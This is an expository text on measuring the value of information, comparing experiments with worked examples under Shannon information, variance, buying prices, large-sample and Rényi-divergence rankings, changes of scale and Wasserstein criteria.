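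Which experiment is better also depends on the decision. N is better for someone who wins a prize of 1 for guessing the state correctly, because it raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, while S raises it only to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. S is better for deciding whether to take an action that earns 1 if the machine is good and loses 9 if it is bad, such as selling a long guarantee on it. This action is worthwhile only if the probability of "good" is above 0.9. N never raises the probability that far, so it has no value here. S proves the machine good with probability 0.15, and the guarantee then earns 1.

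| | N | S |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared distance | 0.090 | 0.075 |
| Shannon information (bits) | 0.278 | 0.300 |
| Worth to someone guessing for a prize of 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Worth to someone facing a payoff of 1 or −9 | 0 | 0.15 |

The cutoff problems of the previous section explain the pattern. Take a cutoff r of at least 0.5, where acting gains 1 − r if the machine is good. With S, the decision-maker acts only on proof that the machine is good, so S is worth 0.15(1 − r). With N, they act on a favourable verdict if r is below 0.8, so N is then worth 0.5(0.8 − r). The two are equal at r = 5/7, about 0.71. By symmetry, N is worth more for cutoffs between 2/7 and 5/7, and S for cutoffs outside that range.

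N does better than the other experiment at middle cutoffs and worse at extreme ones. It ranks higher under squared distance, which weights all cutoffs equally, but lower under entropy, which puts more weight on the extremes. Both sets of weights are proportional to r(1 − r) raised to a power, which is 0 for squared distance and −1 for entropy. The ranking changes at a power of about −0.8.

Someone who has to choose between N and S before knowing what decision the test will serve has a reason to choose S. At every cutoff S is worth at least half as much as N, and the ratio is lowest at a cutoff of 0.5. Every two-state decision is equivalent to a weighted collection of cutoffs, so S is worth at least half as much as N in all of them when the states are equally likely. N can be worth nothing when S is worth something. The test with more Shannon information is therefore also the safer choice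 here, but that isn't true of every pair of tests.

### Choosing by information gain

In *Search as Computation Allocation*, Tuisov (2027) proves that always picking the observation with the most Shannon information can yield an arbitrarily small share of the available value. Tuisov studies algorithms that must decide which computation to run next before they return an answer, but the proof requires only two unknown bits.

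Call the bits X and W. X is a fair coin toss. W is independent of X and equals 1 with some probability q below one half. The decision-maker has to guess both and can look at one of them first, at the same cost either way. A wrong guess about W costs 1, and a wrong guess about X costs a small amount ε. (Tuisov divides both costs by 1 + ε to keep the total loss at or below 1, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

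Looking at X yields 1 bit, and looking at W yields less because W is easier to predict. But a blind guess about X is wrong half the time and an error loses only ε, so looking at X reduces the expected loss by ε/2. A guess that W is 0 is wrong with probability q and an error loses 1, so looking at W reduces the expected loss by q. When ε is below 2q, choosing the observation with more bits achieves only a fraction ε/(2q) of the possible reduction, which approaches zero as ε does. With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.002, X carries 1 bit and W carries 0.47 bits, but looking at X reduces the expected loss by 0.001 and looking at W reduces it by 0.1, so choosing by bits forfeits 99% of the possible reduction.

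Measuring information about the best decision, instead of about the world in general, would give the same number of bits here, because the best decision is to guess the true pair (X, W). Entropy depends on how hard each bit is to predict, not on the loss from a wrong prediction. One can build the losses into the measure, but the result is then a measure made for this decision.

Judging each observation by its immediate value has its own weakness, which Tuisov also discusses. An observation can be worth nothing by itself and still be useful in combination with later ones. For example, one verdict from N is worthless to the seller of guarantees, but two favourable verdicts raise the probability of "good" to 16/17, about 0.94, which is above the cutoff. Two observations of N are therefore worth 0.5 × 0.64 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.04 × 9 = 0.14, but a seller who valued one observation at a time would never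 buy the first.

When the stakes are limited, an experiment that gives very little Shannon information can't be worth much, although one that gives a lot may also be worth very little. Tuisov proves that if losses lie between 0 and L and depend only on the state, an experiment with I nats of information about the state is worth at most L√(I/2). (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.) For the guessing prize, L is 1, and the limit is 0.31 for N and 0.32 for S. N is worth 0.30, almost its limit, while S is worth 0.15.

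### Buying price against gain in utility

So far the payoffs have been in units that the decision-maker averages. When they are sums of money and the decision-maker dislikes risk, two common definitions of the value of information can also conflict. One is the rise in expected utility. The other is the *buying price*, the most that the decision-maker should pay for the information.

*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares the two definitions for an organisation whose departments face different decisions but share a utility function. In its example, the utility of x dollars is 1 − e^(−x/ρ), where ρ is the organisation's risk tolerance. Risk matters less as ρ increases. One department can do nothing or take a bet that wins or loses $1,000 with equal probability. Another can take $1,000 for certain or a bet that wins $2,000 with probability 0.9 and loses $2,000 otherwise.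 Each department could learn the outcome of its own bet before deciding.

For any risk tolerance between $2,200 and $4,850, the gain in expected utility is larger in the department with the $1,000 bet, but the buying price is higher in the department with the $2,000 bet. At a risk tolerance of $3,000, for instance, the gains are 0.142 and 0.123, while the buying prices are about $459 and $623. The rankings differ because the utility curve flattens as money increases. Without information, the department with the $2,000 bet is already as well off as if it had a certain $1,261, while the other department starts from zero. An extra dollar therefore adds less utility in the department with the $2,000 bet, so its higher buying price corresponds to a smaller gain in utility.

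Within a single decision problem, the two definitions always rank sources of information in the same order if utility is linear or exponential, as it is here. The paper proves that across different problems they are sure to agree only if utility is linear, meaning the organisation is indifferent to risk.

The paper favours buying prices because gains in utility depend on how the organisation divides its decisions between departments. If headquarters analyses both departments' decisions together, and their results are independent, the buying prices stay exactly as the departments calculated them, but the gains in utility change. In the example, the gain from the $1,000 bet's result falls from 0.142 to 0.093 in the joint analysis. This is below the other department's 0.123, so the ranking now agrees with the one given by the buying prices.

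### Admitting fewer decisions

The Blackwell order does not rank N and S because it ranks one experiment above another only if the first is at least as good for every decision. Lehmann (1988), in *Comparing Location Experiments*, argued that this requirement is too strong to be a reasonable basis for comparison, and proposed comparing experiments on only some decisions.

His subject was measurement with error, where the Blackwell order can fail to rank instruments that seem easy to rank. Suppose two odometers record how far a wheel has rolled, in turns. The finer one's error is equally likely to be anywhere up to half a turn in either direction, and the coarser one's anywhere up to three quarters of a turn. The finer one is better for most purposes, but not for somebody who wants to know where the tyre valve is and has no other idea how far the wheel has rolled. Only the fraction of a turn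 matters for that question. The finer odometer's errors cover exactly one full turn, so after a reading every position of the valve is still equally likely. The coarser odometer's errors cover one and a half turns. They cover half of the positions twice, so the valve is in that half with probability 2/3.

Lehmann considered only *monotone* decision problems. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes these as problems in which both states and actions have an order, and higher actions are more valuable in higher states. Deciding how much rope to cut to match the distance is monotone, but looking for the valve is not, because the best place to look goes round in a circle as the distance grows. The experiments must also have the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that a higher signal is always stronger evidence for a higher state. Both odometers have this property,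 and Lehmann's order ranks the finer one first. This order ranks more pairs than Blackwell's because it compares experiments only on monotone problems instead of on all decision problems.

Lehmann's restriction still leaves some experiments unranked, including N and S. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) points out that when there are only two states, Lehmann's original class consists of problems with at most two actions, in which the lower action is right in the lower state. Guessing the state and selling a guarantee both belong to this class, and a different test is better for each. Lehmann's restriction is useful when the unknown is a quantity, such as a length or a price, and people's decisions rise and fall with it.

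### The most that an investor would pay

*Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) uses Shannon information to give a complete ranking of experiments. It considers investors who can buy information before they choose an investment, and the ranking requires assumptions about both the investors and the investments.

All the investors start from the same prior. They fear ruin, meaning that their utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Their relative risk aversion, which measures their dislike of gambling with a given share of their wealth, never falls as wealth rises. At the prior, every investment has an expected profit of zero or less, and investors can always stay out of the market, so only information can give them a reason to invest.

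Experiment A ranks at least as high as experiment B if, whenever every such investor with a given level of wealth would refuse A at a given price, they would all refuse B at that price too. This must hold for every price and every level of wealth, and "refuse" means refuse whatever investments are on offer. In effect, the ranking compares the most that anybody in the class would pay for each experiment.

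An investor with logarithmic utility, the least risk-averse member of the class, would pay the most if they had access to all the permitted investments. After a signal, this investor does best by choosing investments that multiply their current wealth in each state by the ratio of the posterior to the prior. After a favourable verdict from N, for example, their wealth is multiplied by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 if the machine is good and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 if it is bad. The expected rise in the logarithm of wealth is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the sum over states of the posterior times log(posterior/prior). Its average over signals is Shannon information.

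An investor of this kind would give up a share 1 − 2^(−I) of their wealth for I bits of information. That share is 17.5% for N and 18.8% for S, so S ranks first.

Some investors still prefer N despite this result. An investor who has $100 and can only place a $1 bet, at even odds, on either state would pay about twice as much for N as for S. With N, this investor bets every time and wins 60 cents on average, while with S they bet only when the state is revealed and win 30 cents on average. The result ranks each experiment by the customer who values it most, which is a sensible criterion for someone selling information to a large and varied market, but less so for a particular buyer.

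The ranking also depends on the prior. In an earlier working paper, Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2011) prove that no numerical ranking of this sort can hold for all priors. For example, if S revealed the state with probability 0.27 instead of 0.3, N would have more Shannon information when the two states are equally likely (0.278 bits against 0.270), but S would have more when the machine is good with probability 0.1 (0.127 bits against 0.105).

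Another result in the working paper bears on why S does well with these investors. Suppose that for each state, at least one investment pays off. Then information that sometimes reveals the state for certain, as S does, is valuable to every investor, however cautious. Information that always leaves some doubt, as N does, may be worthless to some of them, because they may find every available investment too risky unless they know the state for certain.

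### Repeating the experiment

A different way to get a single number is to assume that observations are so cheap that people take many of them. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, study somebody who buys n independent observations of the same experiment and then acts. With a large sample almost everybody takes the right action, so the important quantity is how quickly the remaining chance of a mistake shrinks as n grows.

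For two states, their *efficiency index* comes from the sum, over all signals, of

(probability of the signal if good)^t × (probability of the signal if bad)^(1 − t).

The index is the lowest value of this sum for t between 0 and 1. It measures how much the two states' signals overlap, so a lower index is better. Moscarini and Smith prove that the shortfall from the value of perfect information is close to c × indexⁿ/√n when n is large. Only c depends on the payoffs and the prior, so every decision-maker will prefer the experiment with the lower index once the samples are large enough.

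For N the sum is lowest at t = 1/2, where it equals √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8. For S the blank is the only signal that can appear in both states, so the sum is 0.7 for every t between 0 and 1. S should therefore be more useful in large samples, even to someone who only has to guess the state and gains twice as much from a single observation of N as from one of S.

The theorem requires finitely many states and actions, with one best action in each state. The observations must be independent given the state, and the buyer must fix their number in advance. The theorem also requires that no signal rule out a state, which S violates, and that the evidence not come in equal steps, which N violates because each of its verdicts multiplies the odds by either 4 or 1/4. So the theorem does not strictly cover this pair, but the error probabilities are easy to calculate directly. A guesser who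 uses S errs only if all n results are blanks and the guess then fails, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ. A guesser who uses N follows the majority of the verdicts.

| Repetitions | Chance of a wrong guess with N | Chance of a wrong guess with S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| 7 | 3.33% | 4.12% |
| 8 | 3.33% | 2.88% |
| 9 | 1.96% | 2.02% |
| 10 | 1.96% | 1.41% |
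| 20 | 0.16% | 0.04% |

N has the lower error for up to seven repetitions and again at nine, and S has it at eight and from ten onwards. N leads again at nine because of ties. An eighth verdict can turn a majority of one into a tie but can't reverse it, so it doesn't help a guesser until the ninth is added.

### From each decision-maker to all of them

Moscarini and Smith let the necessary sample size depend on the decision, so someone with unusual payoffs might need a thousand observations before S overtakes N. For this pair, though, ten are enough for every decision. As the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 1, the value of n observations of S falls to zero in a straight line. The value of n observations of N also falls to zero, but along a convex curve, which can't rise above a straight line between its ends. So if S is at least as good at a cutoff of 0.5, which is the guessing problem, it is at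 least as good at every higher cutoff and, by symmetry, at every lower one. Whenever S gives the guesser a lower error, it is therefore at least as good in every decision. This is why the Blackwell order ranks ten observations of S above ten of N, although it does not rank one against one.

Moscarini and Smith had written that two experiments unranked by the Blackwell order stay unranked however often they are repeated. Azrieli (2014), in *Comment on "The Law of Large Demand for Information"*, corrected this claim. He defined one experiment as *eventually sufficient* for another if every large enough sample from it is better for every decision maker than an equally large sample from the other. This relation ranks more pairs than the Blackwell order and fewer than the efficiency index.

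Azrieli left open which experiments stand in this relation. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) answered this for two states in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*. The *Rényi divergence* of order t is the logarithm of the sum that defines the efficiency index, divided by t − 1, where t can now be any positive number. At t = 1 the formula is undefined, so its limit is used instead, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the signal distributions in the two states. One experiment dominates another in large samples if and only if its Rényi divergence is higher at every t, both from the good state to the bad state and from the bad state to the good state.

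The efficiency index uses each experiment's sum only at the value of t where it is lowest. If one experiment has the smaller minimum, each person with a finite number of options prefers it once the sample is large enough. For everyone to prefer it at the same sample size, including people with infinitely many options, it must have the larger divergence at every t, which for t below 1 means the smaller sum. S meets this condition. For t below 1, its sum is 0.7 and N's is at least 0.8. For t of 1 or more, S's divergence is infinite because S sometimes reveals the state with certainty.

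The theorem requires that the weaker experiment never produce evidence arbitrarily close to proof, and that the strongest possible evidence in each direction differ between the two experiments. Mu and colleagues show by example that the theorem can fail without the second requirement. For more than two states, they give necessary conditions and conjecture that these are sufficient. The efficiency index does extend to any finite number of states, where it equals the index for the two states that are hardest to tell apart. Separating the other states better does not raise the index, because in a large sample nearly all the remaining mistakes are confusions between those two.

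The order can switch back and forth before it settles, as it did between eight and ten repetitions of N and S. Mu and colleagues give another example, in which no result from either experiment is conclusive. Two observations of the first experiment are better for every decision maker than two of the second, but three of the first are not better for every decision maker than three of the second.

Their condition also applies when someone can run only one of two unranked experiments, and only once, but will also see evidence from a third, independent source. Mu and colleagues prove that, under the same technical conditions, some third source would make one experiment better than the other for every decision-maker exactly when that experiment has the higher Rényi divergences. Whether two experiments are ranked can therefore depend on what else the decision-maker will learn.

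The large-sample ranking of N and S agrees with their ranking by Shannon information only by coincidence. Mu and colleagues compare a test that reveals the state half the time with one that is right 90% of the time. The revealing test dominates in large samples because it has the lower index (0.5 against 0.6), but when the states are equally likely it provides less Shannon information (0.50 bits against 0.53).

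The weights on cutoffs help explain this. When the two states are equally likely, the sum at t = 1/2 is twice the expected value of √(x(1 − x)), where x is the posterior. Like entropy, this function is concave and is zero at certainty, so it is a valid measure of uncertainty. Its weights are proportional to r(1 − r) raised to the power −3/2, compared with −1 for entropy and 0 for residual variance. For symmetric tests like these, ranking by large-sample performance therefore gives extreme cutoffs even more weight than entropy does. Repetition puts everyone in a similar position to a person with an extreme cutoff, because after many observations the belief is usually close to 0 or 1, and one more result makes a difference only if it is strong enough to bring the belief all the way back.

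### Stopping early

The large-sample rankings assume that the buyer orders the whole sample at once. Many people can instead look at results as they come in and stop when they have seen enough, which can reverse the ranking. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (2026) proves that an experiment that is only rarely informative can rank below another by Moscarini and Smith's criterion but be better for someone who samples one observation at a time, if the budget is large or the cost of each observation is small.

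Suppose S is weakened so that it reveals the state with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3. Its index is then 0.9, which is worse than N's 0.8. If the sample size is fixed in advance, reducing the chance of a wrong guess to one in a million takes about 50 observations of N and about 125 of the weakened S. But someone who can stop early needs only ten observations of the weakened S on average, because they stop at the first revelation and then have no chance of error. To reach the same target with N, they have to continue until one verdict is ahead of the other by ten, which takes about 17 observations on average.

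## Expressing the unknown quantity on another scale

The machine in the earlier examples was either good or bad, so changing the scale could not change how squared distance ranks two tests of it. If a stands for "bad" and b for "good", the variance is (b − a)² × x(1 − x), so choosing different numbers multiplies every test's score by the same factor. When the unknown has three or more possible values, changing the scale can change the ranking, for example when a speed is restated as a travel time or a logarithm.

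### A connection with three possible speeds

Suppose a network connection carries 1, 10 or 100 megabytes per second, with equal probability. Experiment A reveals whether the speed is 100, and experiment B reveals whether it is 1. A user who cares about delay could measure the connection in seconds per megabyte, which gives 1, 0.1 or 0.01. An engineer might prefer the base-10 logarithm of the speed, which is 0, 1 or 2.

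The variance of the speed is 1,998. When A rules out 100, the speeds 1 and 10 remain, with a variance of 20.25. This happens two times in three, so the expected variance after A is 13.5, a reduction of 1,984.5. When B rules out 1, the speeds 10 and 100 remain, with a variance of 2,025, so B's expected reduction is only 648.

| | A (is it 100?) | B (is it 1?) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reduction, speed | 1,984.5 | 648 |
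| Variance reduction, logarithm of speed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance reduction, seconds per megabyte | 0.065 | 0.198 |
| Shannon information on every scale (bits) | 0.918 | 0.918 |

Measured by variance, A therefore contains three times as much information as B, the same amount, or a third as much, depending on the scale. Shannon information doesn't change, because the formula for entropy contains only the probabilities of the states, not the numbers attached to them. On every scale, the user starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty, and either experiment leaves 1 bit two times in three.

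The variance results differ because each scale gives a different decision problem. DeGroot explains in *Changes in Utility as Information* (1984) that variance is the lowest expected loss for someone who has to estimate a number and loses the square of the error. The best estimate is the mean, which is 37 megabytes per second for the speed, 0.37 seconds per megabyte for the time (a speed of 2.7), and 1 for the logarithm (a speed of 10).

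The three estimators also weigh mistakes differently. Someone who estimates the speed loses 8,100 by answering 10 when the truth is 100, but only 81 by answering 1 when the truth is 10. For someone who estimates the time, the second mistake gives a loss a hundred times as large as the first. The two losses are equal on the logarithmic scale. Test A is therefore better for the person estimating speed, and test B for the person estimating time.

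Rewriting the unknown quantity on another scale leaves the decision unchanged only if the payoffs are rewritten to match. If the connection takes t seconds per megabyte, its speed is 1/t megabytes per second, so a person whose loss is the squared error in speed loses (1/t − estimate)². A is still worth 1,984.5 to that person, whether they write the unknown as speed or as seconds per megabyte.

When the unknown has several parts, a change of units can reverse a ranking. Suppose a length in metres and a mass in kilograms are independent, each with a variance of 1. One instrument halves the variance of the length, and another cuts the variance of the mass to 0.2. The remaining variances add up to 1.5 for the first instrument and 1.2 for the second, so the second looks better. If the length is expressed in centimetres, however, its variance starts at 10,000. The totals are then 5,001 for the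 first instrument and 10,000.2 for the second, so the first looks better.

*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) describes a criterion that avoids this problem, called *D-optimality*. It minimises the volume of the region of plausible values instead of the average variance. For independent unknowns, this means minimising the product of the variances. That product is 2.5 times as large for the first instrument as for the second in either unit. D-optimality gives the same answer after any invertible linear change of the unknowns. When all the distributions are normal and the measurements are linear, it also maximises Shannon information.

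### Entropy of a continuous quantity

A continuous unknown has a probability density f instead of a list of probabilities, and the usual counterpart of entropy is *differential entropy*, −∫ f(x) log₂ f(x) dx. For a point equally likely to lie anywhere on a one-metre rod, this is 0 bits if position is measured in metres, 6.6 bits in centimetres and about −10 bits in kilometres. Commenges (2015), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, considers differential entropy a problematic measure of information, mainly because it can be negative.

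If y = g(x) for a smooth function g that always rises or always falls, the density of y is the density of x divided by |g′(x)|, the rate at which g stretches the scale at that point. The differential entropy of y is therefore that of x plus the expected value of log₂|g′(x)|. For a change of units, g′ is constant, so the entropies before and after a signal shift by the same amount and their difference stays the same. For a nonlinear change, such as from speed to time, the shift depends on the belief about x, so it can differ before and after the signal.

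For example, suppose the speed can be anything from 1 to 100, its base-10 logarithm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the user learns from a test whether the speed is above or below 10.

| Measure and scale | "Above 10" (bits) | "Below 10" (bits) | Average (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy, logarithm of speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in entropy, speed | −0.66 | 2.66 | 1 |
| Fall in entropy, seconds per megabyte | 2.66 | −0.66 | 1 |
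| Kullback-Leibler divergence, every scale | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result "above 10" raises entropy on the speed scale, because it leaves most of the original range and spreads the belief more evenly. The same result lowers entropy on the time scale, because it confines the unknown to a small part of its range. So even the sign of the information in a single result can depend on the scale.

The average fall in entropy doesn't change with the scale, because the posteriors average to the prior. The expected value of log₂|g′(x)|, averaged over the posteriors, therefore equals its expected value under the prior, and the shifts cancel. The Kullback-Leibler divergence stays the same even for a single observation, because it depends on the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density, and the new scale divides both by the same |g′(x)|. In this example the ratio is 2 wherever the posterior is positive,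 which gives 1 bit. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, state the general result that linear changes of scale don't alter the fall in entropy from one observation, while no one-to-one change alters the divergence or the expected information gain.

Fisher information, another standard measure in statistics, depends on the scale. It measures how sharply the probabilities of the signals respond to a small change in the unknown. Switching from speed to its natural logarithm multiplies the Fisher information by the square of the speed. Suppose one sensor has a Fisher information of 1 near a speed of 1 and none near 10, while another has 0.05 near 10 and none near 1. If the two speeds are equally likely, the first sensor averages 0.5 and the second 0.025 on the speed scale, but on the logarithmic scale they average 0.5 and 2.5. *Bayesian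 experimental design without posterior calculations* (2019) notes that the best design by average Fisher information can change with the scale, while the best design by Shannon information does not.

### The case for Lindley's measure

In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) proposed the expected gain in Shannon information as a measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Independence of scale is attractive for this purpose, since a scientist who records times knows as much as one who records the corresponding speeds. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), the measure is now widely used to design experiments.

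Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that this purpose can also be treated as a decision problem. He started from the premise that scientists usually have no clear idea how valuable their results will be. Their action is to report a probability distribution, and their utility is a proper scoring rule, under which only an honest report maximizes expected utility. The utility must also be *local*, which means that it depends on the report only through the density given to the true value.

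If the payoff is also smooth, it must have the form

A log q(θ) + B(θ),

where θ is the true value, q(θ) is the reported density there, A is a positive constant and B is any function of the truth. The scientist's report can't affect B, and B has the same expected value with or without the experiment. The expected gain from the experiment is therefore A times Lindley's measure.

This form also explains the independence of scale. Expressing the unknown quantity as g(θ) divides the reported density by |g′(θ)|, which subtracts log|g′(θ)| from the score. That amount depends only on the true value of θ, so it cancels as B does. With squared error, the change caused by moving to a nonlinear scale also depends on the estimate, so it does not cancel.

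Locality is the debatable assumption. An essay with the same title as Bernardo's paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, calls it reasonable but harder to justify than honesty. Under locality, a forecast gets no credit for probability placed close to the true value. Suppose the connection's speed is 100. One forecaster gave probability one half each to 100 and 10, and another gave one half each to 100 and 1. Both receive the same score, although the first was less wrong about the speed. That makes sense if the states are unrelated hypotheses, but it is hard to defend when they are points on a scale.

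Lindley also argued that only this measure adds up over successive observations, but DeGroot pointed out that every measure derived from a decision problem does so in expectation.

### How far apart the states lie

Shannon information is also not the only measure that is independent of scale. With finitely many states, the sum of the squared changes in their probabilities is too, and its expected value is 1/3 for both A and B. The value of an experiment to someone who wins a prize of 1 for guessing the speed is also independent of scale, and it is again 1/3 for both. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) sets out minimal requirements for a measure of information. The only essential one is that it respects the Blackwell order, which all of these measures do.

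A measure that is unchanged by every one-to-one transformation is also unchanged by transformations that scramble the order of the states. Suppose experiment C reveals whether the speed is 10. It provides 0.918 bits, the same as A and B, but it doesn't help someone estimate the logarithm of the speed under squared error. If the speed is 10, the best estimate is 1. If it isn't, the logarithm is equally likely to be 0 or 2, so the best estimate is still 1. C therefore leaves the expected loss at 0.67, while A and B each reduce it to 0.17.

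Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia (2025), in *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria*, raise the related concern that, in imaging, Shannon information can favour a design that reconstructs one pixel perfectly and leaves great uncertainty elsewhere. For a normally distributed pixel, the gain in bits is half the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which its variance shrinks. If an image has ten independent pixels of this kind, each with a variance of 1, cutting every variance to a quarter yields 10 bits, while cutting only one to about a four-millionth yields 11 bits and leaves the other nine pixels as uncertain as before.

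Their alternative is based on the *Wasserstein distance*, the least effort needed to turn the prior into the posterior by moving probability along the scale. In its simplest form, effort is the probability moved times the distance, so moving a probability of 0.1 from speed 1 to speed 10 takes 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and moving it from speed 1 to speed 100 takes 9.9. Helin and colleagues prove that the resulting measure respects the Blackwell order when there are finitely many states. But because this measure uses distances, it again depends on the scale. A and B score 42 and 24 when the unknown quantity is expressed as speed, 0.67 each when it is expressed as the logarithm of speed, and 0.24 and 0.42 when it is expressed as seconds per megabyte.

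*A Geometric Approach to Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) treats this dependence as an advantage, because experimenters can choose a notion of distance that reflects what they want from the results. Yang, Dong and Wu (2026) are more critical in *Bayesian Experimental Design for Model Discrepancy Calibration*, showing that the Wasserstein distance can give a higher score to a vaguer posterior if it lies near the edge of the range. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 10 on a straight road. Learning that it is exactly at 0 scores 5.8, while learning that it is at either 7 or 9, with equal probability, scores 9.4.

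Yang and colleagues call this a false reward, but whether it is false depends on the decision. Someone estimating the position under squared error would already have chosen 0, so the exact news is worth nothing to them. The vaguer news moves their estimate to 8 and is worth 8² = 64. In a test problem about locating a source, Yang and colleagues found that the Kullback-Leibler divergence usually led to faster learning when the model of the experiment was correct, while Wasserstein distances were more robust when it was wrong.

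### Details that do not affect the payoff

Shannon information also depends on what the description of the state includes. Suppose the description covers both the connection's speed and the toss of a fair coin in another room. An experiment that reveals only the coin provides 1 bit, more than A or B, but has no value to anybody whose payoff depends on the speed alone. If A also revealed the coin, its score would rise from 0.918 to 1.918 bits, but its value would stay the same. The invariance result does not apply here because adding the coin splits each state in two, which is not a one-to-one change.

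One remedy is to count only information about what the decision depends on. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) separates the quantity of interest from *nuisance parameters*, other unknowns that affect the data, and looks for observations that are informative mainly about the quantity of interest. Merging states can serve the same purpose. If the user only needs to know whether the connection can carry video, which takes at least 10 megabytes per second, the speeds 10 and 100 become one state. B then provides 0.918 bits about whether the connection can carry video, and A provides only 0.252.

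Commenges compares two forecasts of wind speed. One is a normal distribution around 100 km/h with a standard deviation of 10. The other gives equal weight to two narrow normal distributions, around 50 and 200 km/h, each with a standard deviation of 3. The second has a far larger variance but a lower differential entropy (4.6 bits against 5.4), because its probability is concentrated in two small ranges. For someone who fears a devastating storm, with winds above 150 km/h, the second forecast is clearly more uncertain. Commenges resolves the conflict by replacing the wind speed with the yes-or-no question of whether it will exceed 150 km/h. On that question, the second forecast has both higher variance and higher entropy.

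Merging states does not account for how much an error lowers the payoff. In Tuisov's example of two unknown bits, both affect the payoff, but one affects it far more than the other.

It can also be unclear whether the relevant unknown is a feature of the world or a future event that depends on it. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, and the two cases are equally likely. Learning which case holds provides 1 bit about the coin's bias but only 0.03 bits about the next toss. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that, when observations are independent given the parameter, a sample never contains more information about the next observation than about the parameter. In the normal and lifetime models they study, the gap grows rapidly with the sample size. The best design for learning the parameter may therefore not be the best for prediction. However, they find that designing for the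 parameter loses much less information about the next observation than designing for prediction loses about the parameter.

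## Counting information in observations, precision or correlation

Changing the scale of the unknown can change which of two experiments contains more information. If the unknown, the decision and the experiments stay fixed, and each experiment in a family is better than the one before it, every sensible measure puts the experiments in the same order. But different measures can still assign them different numbers, which can change the shape of the graph of value against amount.

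### One spring, four units

A laboratory wants to know how far a spring stretches per kilogram. Let s be the difference between the true figure and the maker's figure. The laboratory's prior for s is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, in suitable units. It has to report an estimate of s, and its loss is the square of its error, so without evidence it reports 0 and its expected loss is 1.

To learn about s, the laboratory hangs a weight of t kilograms on the spring and measures the stretch with a ruler. The reading differs from what the maker's figure implies by

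y = ts + e,

where e is the ruler's error, again normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A heavier weight makes s show up more strongly, while the ruler's error stays the same, so t is the *signal strength*.

Dividing y by t gives s plus an error with variance 1/t². Averaging n separate readings with a one-kilogram weight gives s plus an error with variance 1/n. One reading with t kilograms is therefore exactly as good as n = t² readings with one kilogram. For example, hanging three kilograms once is as good as hanging one kilogram nine times. The number n is also the *precision* of the evidence, which is the reciprocal of its error variance. It doesn't have to be a whole number.

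With normal distributions, the precision of the posterior is the precision of the prior plus the precision of the evidence, here 1 + n. The posterior variance and the expected loss are both 1/(1 + n). The value of the evidence is the reduction in expected loss, 1 − 1/(1 + n) = n/(1 + n). In terms of signal strength t, where n = t², this is t²/(1 + t²).

The correlation r between the reading and s is a third possible label. The reading has variance 1 + t² and its covariance with s is t, so r = t/√(1 + t²). The value, t²/(1 + t²), is therefore r².

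When a signal has normal noise, its Shannon information, measured in nats, grows with precision at a rate of half the remaining mean squared error. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* proves this, and *Beyond the I-MMSE relation* (2023) extends it to higher derivatives. For the spring, the remaining error is 1/(1 + n), so integrating half of it from zero to n gives I = ½ ln(1 + n). Then 1 + n = exp(2I), and the value is 1 − exp(−2I).

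| Label | Value | Marginal value at zero | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision or number of readings, n | n/(1 + n) | 1 | concave |
| Signal strength, t | t²/(1 + t²) | 0 | convex up to t = 0.577, then concave |
| Correlation, r | r² | 0 | convex throughout |
| Shannon information in nats, I | 1 − exp(−2I) | 2 | concave |

The first reading is worth 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12, so returns diminish when information is counted in readings. When it is counted in weight, the first 0.1 kilograms is worth 0.010 and the next 0.1 is worth 0.029. The value of t kilograms is t²/(1 + t²), whose second derivative is (2 − 6t²)/(1 + t²)³, so marginal returns increase until t = 1/√3, or about 0.577, where the evidence is worth 0.25. Marginal returns to correlation increase over the whole range from 0 to 1. Going from 0 to 0.5 is worth 0.25, and going from 0.5 to 1 is worth 0.75. Returns to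 bits diminish quickly because each bit cuts the variance to a quarter, so the first bit is worth 0.75 and the second 0.19.

Experiments can be labelled in ways other than these four. Labelling each experiment by its value would make the graph a straight line, and suitable labels can produce any other continuous increasing curve. So we can't tell from a curve of value against amount alone whether information has diminishing returns.

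Economists have indexed information differently in much the same problem. As Chade and Schlee recount, Radner and Stiglitz's example of linear prediction has a normal unknown and a normal signal, indexed by their correlation. The marginal value of information at zero correlation is zero. In 1985 Kenneth Arrow studied a linear prediction model with the signal indexed by precision, and found that the value of information was concave in precision.

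### Relabelling the costs as well

Chade and Schlee argue that increasing returns are not only an artefact of the units, because a buyer of information has to compare its value with its cost. If costs are also assigned to the experiments, changing the units changes both the value curve and the cost curve.

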